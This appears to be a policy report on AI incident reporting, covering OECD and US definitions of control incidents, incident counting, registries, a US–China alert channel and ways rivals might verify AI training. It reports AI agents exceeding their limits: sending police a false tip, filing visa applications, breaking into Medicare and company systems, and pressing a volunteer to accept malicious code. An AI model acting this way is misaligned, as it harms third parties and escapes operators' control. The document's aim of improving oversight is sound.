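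### What a count of news stories measures

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects cases from international news in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD classes a case as an incident if it involves actual harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm.

The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, with 29 items to record about an incident, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The framework is voluntary and is meant to make reports from different countries comparable, even if their laws differ.

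Counting news stories is cheap and needs no company's permission. But the number of cases in the press depends on journalists as well as on AI:

*reported cases = actual cases × share that reach the news*

Business Standard (2026) quoted Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, as saying of the OECD's data that "before elections, you get a spike". Some of that spike is probably real, since people have more reason to make political deepfakes before a vote, but wider news coverage could exaggerate it. Suppose that 100 cases occur in an ordinary month and 10% reach the news, while 120 occur in the month before an election and 30% reach the news. Reported cases would more than triple, from 10 to 36, while actual cases would rise by only 20%.

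Late disclosure also makes incidents seem more recent than they are. The Medicare break-in happened in June but reached the news in September, and the false tip from July reached the news in October. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge of misbehaving agents in the autumn, when developers had already begun tightening their controls.

The total is even harder to know. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. In one of them, in May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026). The TechRadar article was written by an executive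 at a security company, who puts the true number above 80 by his own tally. He sells protection against such incidents and doesn't explain how he counted, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Two separate lists would give a better estimate. If developers report 60 incidents, victims report 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the developers have caught 12 of the victims' 20, or 60%. Their own 60 then suggest a total of about

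*60 × 20 ÷ 12 = 100.*

The method assumes that the lists are independent. At present many victims learn of an incident only because the developer tells them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. An international registry should therefore record who noticed each incident first.

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't explain what caused them. Grobelnik said that the people monitoring them "don't have any notion of causality". A news story can establish that a false tip reached a police website, but not whether the model's training, its instructions or the surrounding software was at fault. Rerunning the task may not identify the cause either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop pointed out that AI systems can produce different outputs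 under similar conditions. Investigators then depend on records preserved at the time of the incident.

### The American definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* identifies the two agencies as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST's part came from CAISI. That body now has "Super Intelligence" in its name and the initials CAISSI, after President Trump ordered officials to use that term, or "SI", instead of "AI".

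The practices define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the agents' task, or the controls that ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that American law on cybersecurity incidents treats a computer system as the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source.

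"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an attacker hides an instruction on a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies do not count that as a control incident. So the American definition sorts events by cause, while the OECD sorts them by harm, and the same event can get different labels:

| Event | OECD | US practices |
|---|---|---|
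| An agent opens non-public Medicare files | Incident or hazard, depending on whether unauthorised access counts as harm | Control incident |
| An agent sends police a false tip, which ends up as spam | Probably a hazard | Control incident if "significant" |
| An agent presses a volunteer to accept malicious code, and the volunteer refuses | Hazard | Control incident |
| Spies use Claude to break into companies | Incident | Neither, because people gave the orders |

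Researchers who want to know whether models exceed their limits need the American way of sorting, and governments that want to know how much damage AI does need the OECD's. But counts from the two should not be added together, and a fall in one does not mean the other has fallen.

The Philadelphia case shows how much depends on the word "implicit". The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A developer that counted only explicit limits could say that the model broke none. Under the American definition, it would also have to consider what a reasonable operator wanted, and a reasonable operator plainly would not want false evidence sent to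 the police.

The TechRadar article objects that excluding attacks through hidden instructions leaves potential victims with a blind spot. This objection has merit in the first hours of an incident, when the victim can see what an agent did but not why, so an initial report should not depend on the cause. The article's wider complaint that the practices overlook victims is only partly fair. The practices call for operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with them, but include no advice for victims on defending themselves.

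Several practices address problems that the summer's investigations exposed. Operators should preserve model versions, test environments and logs that agents cannot alter. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps them should come from a different family than the model under investigation. METR lacked this safeguard when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which Sol had taken part. Before restarting, operators should check that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it.

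Under the practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an operator first meets any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily tells CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. It should also share details with the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible". NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that all of them can learn, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. The voluntary practices combine the two. Near misses fit information sharing better, because a company will disclose them more readily if the recipient isn't deciding whether to punish it.

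In November NIST followed up with a plan to revise its general incident response guide. It is considering one part on cyber incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### "Not optional"

A week before these voluntary practices appeared, the White House had said reporting was compulsory. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed the false tip and other cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions. In two cases the model had obtained public data without paying the usual fee. A test model had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August, but the department processed none.

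The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier, responded the same day. Joe Gabriel Simonson, a Federal Trade Commission spokesman, wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the task force called reporting a critical national security duty and said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate remedies.

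UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* treated this as a new requirement, but noted that the statement included no penalties or way of checking compliance. The statement also did not define "immediately". On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). For now, reporting is a political demand and not a legal requirement. The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations.

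It may still have some effect, because the companies want the government's goodwill and the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several of them. It also marks a change from early September, when, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration's draft framework for AI had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by models before release. Many of the incidents that developers have disclosed since July happened before release.

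### What a near-miss record needs

AISI's report of 4 August is the fullest public account of this type of failure. AISI's agents acted against real projects and people online in 10 of 122 runs of its July cybersecurity challenge. AISI counted 19 separate actions and reported no resulting harm.

An official could honestly record this as 1, 10 or 19 incidents, depending on whether they count tests, runs or actions. A common record therefore has to define what counts as one incident. Otherwise, if AISI reported 19 actions and a developer reported one "episode" involving hundreds of agents, a simple count would make AISI look worse.

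It also has to include the number of runs. Ten out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. A company that reports "two near misses" might mean two in 20 runs or two in 20,000, a rate of 10% or 0.01%. The test conditions matter just as much. AISI gave its agents open internet access and had some of the developers' safeguards switched off to find out what the models could do. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading AISI's numbers as a failure rate for products on sale.

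That article proposes a short standard record for such events. The table applies most of its items, with the number of runs added, to the British tests and the Philadelphia tip:

| Item | AISI's July tests | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A cybersecurity challenge | Invent and perform tasks on random web pages |
| Limits and safeguards | Open internet; some safeguards off | No logins, accounts, purchases or destructive submissions; forms allowed by omission |
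| Runs | 122 | Not given in press accounts |
| Action beyond the task | 19 actions in 10 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code | One false tip |
| Effect on others | No harm found; a volunteer refused the code | None on the investigation; police spent time checking |
| Changes afterwards | More network isolation, real-time monitoring, safer test design | Anthropic stopped the process and added a validation step |

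An incident record should separate what an agent did from theories about why. An agent's explanation of its conduct is evidence, but it can't replace logs from the system the agent entered, because the agent doesn't write those logs. Philadelphia police could confirm Anthropic's account because the submission was still in their tip records.

The record would be more useful to readers in other countries if it included the exact instructions and the results for each model. Readers could then tell whether the operator had forbidden the action and whether one model caused most of the problems. The record should also indicate whether anyone looked for similar events in other runs, because a finding of no other cases is reassuring only if someone searched for them.

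### The proposals of autumn 2026

Three proposals would make incident reporting international. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee AI models with strong cyber skills. The body would set standards for containing these models during tests and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the scientists also want such models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

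At a remote meeting organised by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text supporting independent assessments and better incident reporting. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Japan's prime minister stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models. Britain promised to raise the subject at the G20 during its 2027 presidency.

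On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk "within the next year" and said it should be "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

The scientists' registry is the most useful of these for early warning, because it specifies what information would be collected. It also directly addresses the summer's failures. Australia might have checked its own servers sooner if it had known in July what agents from the same company had done elsewhere. The Paris text's advantage is that companies have signed it, but they can decide which results are too sensitive for the directory.

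### Secrecy, liability and too many reports

Publishing the technical details of an attack can help other attackers. This is a good reason to delay publication until the victim has fixed the flaw, but not to hide that an incident occurred. A registry could keep the technical report confidential and publish a short summary with the date, the type of action, the effect and the remedy.

Victims also have reasons to stay silent. In September, a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the Medicare break-in without mutual consent. A delay of a few days is reasonable while the flaw is being repaired. But if the victim can delay publication indefinitely, other organisations with the same flaw stay exposed, so the registry should set a date for publishing a summary.

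Liability is a harder problem, because a frank report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", and Australia is examining whether OpenAI broke Australian law. National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which can keep the findings confidential. This is sensible for one company, but if every company does it, developers learn less from each other.

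American aviation has a partial solution. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for an accident or a crime. An AI registry could similarly protect companies that promptly report near misses, while leaving victims free to sue over damage. The protection should lapse if a company knew about a near miss and delayed reporting it, because otherwise it would face no penalty for reporting late.

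Some people fear that a registry would receive more reports than its staff could read. Suppose it receives 10,000 a year, of which 100 are important, and the staff can study 500. If they choose these at random, they will see about five of the important ones. If they choose at random from only the reports in which an agent reached someone else's system, and there are 1,000 of these, including 90 important ones, they will see about 45. Companies could report all other cases as monthly totals, along with the number of runs. This would also reduce the burden on small developers, which can't afford searches on OpenAI's scale.

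Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her case is strong on paper, because the Commission can demand information, test models and fine companies. None of the autumn proposals would give an international body such definite powers.

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that autonomous agents require a faster and more flexible response than Europe's existing approaches, including real-time monitoring. It describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. Reporting duties depend on someone knowing whose agent did the damage. OpenAI could identify its own test agents from its logs, but a victim would find it much harder to trace an agent to one of thousands of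 private operators.

Incident reports under the AI Act go to Brussels, which doesn't alert governments outside the EU, such as Australia's. The Commission could close this gap without a new treaty, because the Act already allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. It could negotiate these agreements now and forward an incident report as soon as it learns that an AI agent has entered another country's systems.

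## The US–China incident channel and checks between rivals

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They have not published a definition of an incident or a way to check each other's reports. Neither government can demand records from the other country's developers, whereas the European Commission can demand them from companies that sell AI models in Europe.

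### Two accounts of the September agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts, which are short. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two things a day later in nearly identical terms, with "AI" in place of "SI".

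According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. This difference is harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general, but it could cause problems in a written definition of what the channel covers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and a channel limited to such AI would cover none of the break-ins of 2026.

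The texts also differ on the date of the next exchange. The White House promised it "by" November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China promised it "in" November. The first dialogue took place during a round of trade talks shortly before the summit, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report that gives 27 November as the date of the second dialogue.

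It is unclear whether the second dialogue took place. Press accounts up to 4 December mention neither a meeting on 27 November nor a cancellation. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

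Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a written commitment would be hard to check, because an officer who approves every recommendation from a machine within two seconds is "involved", and satellite images can't show how carefully he considered each one.

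### Who would call whom

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

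The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident means a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". The second question matters as much as the first, because the officials named so far run economic policy, while security agencies or companies would probably notice a break-in first. In the Medicare case, nobody read OpenAI's email for about 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after it was sent. That delay caused no crisis between Australia and the United States, which are allies, but a similar delay between rivals could be much more dangerous.

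Because the dialogue began inside the trade talks, trade disputes may also disrupt it. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. If Beijing suspends the trade talks in protest, the AI dialogue could stop with them. A duty desk with its own staff and telephone line would be easier to keep open. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might be better suited to urgent alerts.

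### The nuclear centres of 1987

The United States and the Soviet Union answered Wu's two questions in advance. In September 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, with staff on duty around the clock and a dedicated link for written messages. The agreement listed the first subjects for these messages, mainly missile launches. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

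The other side can check such a notice with its own satellites and radars. If a missile rises from the wrong place or heads in the wrong direction, the recipient knows within minutes. The recipient therefore doesn't need to trust the notice in advance, and each accurate one makes the next more credible. The arrangement has also survived bad relations. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

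A notice has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that Russia was not the target.

The nuclear centres are also a closer precedent for AI. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same link for cyber incidents that one side might mistake for an attack. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The link delivered the warning but could not establish who was responsible. Russia continued to deny responsibility, and the two countries had no shared instrument for checking each other's claims.

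### A network that listens for explosions

The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 has a shared monitoring network, with more than 300 working stations around the world. They record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their readings to a centre in Vienna, which passes them to all member states without accusing anyone. Each government then judges the same data for itself.

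When North Korea tested a nuclear device in February 2013, the network recorded the tremor within minutes. Fifty-five days later, a station in Japan detected radioactive gases consistent with the test. The two kinds of evidence have different sources of error, so together they are much stronger than two seismic readings would be.

The network has already helped with a dispute between the United States and China. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the test-ban organisation replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. Its stations can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so the reply limited how large any explosion could have been but didn't rule out a much smaller or muffled test. Inspectors could investigate further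 by visiting the site, but only once the treaty enters into force, and neither country has ratified it.

Nuclear signals are checkable because the event is physical, because outsiders can measure it without the suspect's help, and because the claim is narrow enough for a reading to contradict it. An AI incident usually lacks the second property. Most of the evidence is in the logs of the company that ran the model. However, when an agent breaks into a computer abroad, it also leaves traces there. How much a recipient could check would therefore depend on the type of notice:

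| Notice | What the recipient could check alone |
|---|---|
| "Our agent entered your server at this address on this date" | Its own server's logs |
| "Someone has stolen one of our models" | Almost nothing, unless a copy appears |
| "An AI system contributed to the crash on your market" | Trading records, but perhaps not who or what placed the orders |
| "A model we have not released can attack power grids" | Nothing, without access to the model |

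The first type comes closest to a missile notice, and the channel would do well to start with it.

### The traces of a large training run

Large training runs are physical too. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the level at which the EU presumes "systemic risk". It uses 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run takes

*5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days.*

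If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts throughout, roughly as much as 110,000 American homes. That is hard to hide for almost five months, but the developer can make the traces smaller:

| How the developer trains | Duration | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips at one site | 145 days | 140 megawatts |
| 50,000 chips at one site | 289 days | 70 megawatts |
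| 10,000 chips at each of ten sites, with a quarter of the speed lost to communication between them | 193 days | 14 megawatts |
| Two years later, 10,000 chips at one site, with methods that need a tenth of the operations | 145 days | 14 megawatts |

Splitting the run delays the developer by 48 days, but each of the ten sites looks like an ordinary data centre. The last row is more worrying because the developer doesn't have to hide anything. It applies the tenfold fall in computing needs every two years that Ho and colleagues cite, so a system that could detect the training of today's leading model might miss the training of an equally capable one in 2028.

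### Five ways to check without the model

Researchers have proposed several ways for rivals to check each other's AI work without handing over their models. They are at very different stages:

| Method | What it shows | How a state could evade it | Maturity in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales | An upper limit on computing power | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, making its own | In use for export controls, with known leaks |
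| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Smaller sites, disguised buildings, private power plants | Works now for large sites |
| Tamper-resistant records on chips | What work the chips did | Unregistered chips, physical attacks on the hardware | Some parts exist; nobody has proved a full system against a state |
| Inspections | Whether equipment and records match a declaration | Undeclared sites, delays, moved equipment | Familiar from arms control; no AI agreement provides for them |
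| Protected whistleblowers | Hidden projects, ignored warnings, intentions | Intimidation, keeping each team ignorant of the others | Some domestic laws; no protected route between rivals |

Chip tracking can miss computing power that is smuggled, rented abroad or built on Chinese chips. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The American rules of November restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. The Chinese company Alibaba says it is training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, but export records don't cover either kind of chip.

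Small leaks matter because the total number of chips is so large. If regulators could locate 97% of three million advanced chips, that would be an excellent result for most kinds of customs control, but the missing 3% would still be 90,000 chips, almost enough for the run above.

Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Epoch AI already combines such images with building permits to estimate the power capacity of large AI data centres. Power use shows when a site is busy, but a centre running a model for customers can look much like one training a new model. Images of a rival's data centre also won't show whether its computers belong to an AI developer, a bank or a film studio.

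### Records that a rival can trust

Records on the chips themselves could answer part of this question. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a scheme that works in several steps:

1. While it trains a model, each chip occasionally stores a hash of the model's current state.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read the stored hashes.
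4. They rerun short parts of the recorded training and see whether the results match.

If they match, the inspectors know that the developer's account of that training is true. They can do the rerunning inside the developer's own building, so that the model never leaves it. Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a secret run used 5% of a country's registered chips, and inspectors picked 60 at random, the chance that they would pick at least one from the run is

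*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.*

This result applies only to registered chips. A smuggled chip isn't on the list, so inspectors can't select it, however many chips they examine. Tamper-resistant records therefore need a reliable count of chips, which smuggling undermines.

The owner of a chip also has physical access to it, which makes tampering easier. In 2025 security researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with such access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from modern secure processors and forge the proofs those processors issue. A state could spend far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, including separate monitoring devices attached to the chips and programmes for whistleblowers. It concluded that governments could eventually use these methods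 to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested.

Trust in the hardware is also a political problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a monitoring device that the other designed. Both would need to be able to take the device apart, or to choose at random which devices go to a laboratory and which go into service.

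Inspections could find what remote methods miss, but inspectors would work near valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem by agreeing on a few permitted measurements, such as checking whether an object gives off neutrons, that don't reveal how a warhead works. AI inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and compare power meter readings with the declared work, all without looking at a model's weights.

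Whistleblowers are the only source in the table that can reveal what people intended. For example, an engineer might know that managers ignored a warning, which a meter can't detect. California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and the EU opened a confidential reporting tool in late 2025. But an engineer who reports a secret project to a rival government can expect to be charged with espionage. Reporting to a neutral international body would be safer but still dangerous. The body would also need to check each report, because either government could send a false informant.

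### Scale is not ability

Even if all five methods worked, four of them would mostly measure the amount of computing. Two models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations each can differ greatly in capability, depending on their data, their training methods and the software around them (the harness). OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one test by changing two harness settings, which required no further training and which satellites could not have detected.

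An inspector might also find a huge training run and assume that it threatens security when the model is for weather forecasts. A rule based on computing power is therefore more useful for choosing which runs to investigate than for judging whether they are a threat. Once a large run has been flagged, the model itself has to be tested, and a rival can do that without help only if the weights are open.

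Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, suggests that the US–China AI dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements might be easier to verify than a limit on training. Each government could show the other its rules, the name of the tester and the date of the test, without revealing the results. This information would prove that a test took place but not that it was a good one.

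### Whether an unverified channel reduces danger

The best argument for the channel is that it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. He warned, as The Straits Times reports, that neither government has a clear way to convince the other that it did not attack on purpose. Some analysts consider the AI agreement the summit's most consequential outcome, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

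Sceptics can point out that a state may refuse to use the channel. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a telephone link. The channel could also give a state that attacks on purpose a ready-made excuse, because the state could send a false notice blaming a runaway agent.

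The effect depends on how often attackers would lie. Take some invented numbers. A government finds foreign AI agents in one of its networks and thinks there is a 30% chance that they came by accident. The other side would send a notice after 80% of accidents. The table shows how likely an accident is once a notice arrives:

| Share of attackers who send a false notice | Probability of an accident after a notice |
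|---|---|
| 5% | 87% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 60% | 36% |

If 80% of attackers lied, a notice would leave the probability at 30%. So the channel is useful as long as a false notice is harder to send than a true one. The agreement could help by requiring details that an attacker would rather not give, such as the addresses the agents used and every system they entered. An attacker who supplies them helps the victim remove the intruders, and one who leaves some out risks exposure when the victim finds the rest.

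The absence of a notice is also evidence, and this may be the larger danger. If 20% of attackers lie, the absence of a notice lowers the probability of an accident from 30% to about 10%, so a government might treat a real accident as an attack. Yet OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare break-in and could not have warned anyone sooner. Both governments should therefore agree that a late notice is not evidence of guilt. Better still, either side should be able to ask "Is this yours?" and get a first reply within hours, even if that reply is "We are checking."

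An unverified channel is probably worth having, because it takes few resources to run and the recipient can decide how far to rely on it. Under the cost-loss rule, a government that receives a notice should check its logs and isolate the affected machines whether or not it believes the explanation, but it should demand much more evidence before ruling out an attack. The channel would do harm if officials relied on it instead of seeking that evidence.

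### Warnings that slow a competitor

A government can also exploit a real danger. Suppose China warns the United States that a new training method produces uncontrollable agents, and proposes that both countries stop using it. Even if the warning is sincere, China gains if American developers stop and Chinese ones secretly continue. The same holds with the countries reversed, so each side has a reason to exaggerate its own warnings and doubt the other's.

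Chinese open models trailed closed frontier models on cyber tasks by five and a half months, at the midpoint of AISI's July estimate. A three-month American pause would use up more than half of that lead, and no government would accept that on its rival's word.

Public statements have already mixed safety with competition. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's foreign ministry accuses Washington of drawing a "technological iron curtain" with export controls that Washington justifies on national security grounds. Both governments may be right about particular risks, but a Chinese official who receives an American warning about a Chinese model will wonder whether it is the first step towards another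 trade restriction, especially if trade negotiators deliver it.

A few rules would make such misuse harder. A warning about a capability should include a test that recipients can run on their own models, so that they don't have to trust the sender's results. The sender should say what it has done about the danger at home. A state weakens its case if it asks others to halt a method it still uses, though verifying that it has stopped would require some of the checks described above. Incident alerts and proposals for restrictions should go to different people, so that suspicion about a proposal doesn't delay an urgent alert.

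Warnings can also reveal secrets, because a rival notified that an agent escaped learns what the agent can do and where its developer's security is weak. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so the two governments will have to do without the detailed declarations that a treaty would require. For break-ins, they can start with a short notice that gives the time, the network addresses involved, whether the agents have stopped, and whom to call. The recipient can check the time and addresses against its own logs, and after a year both sides could count how many notices were accurate.
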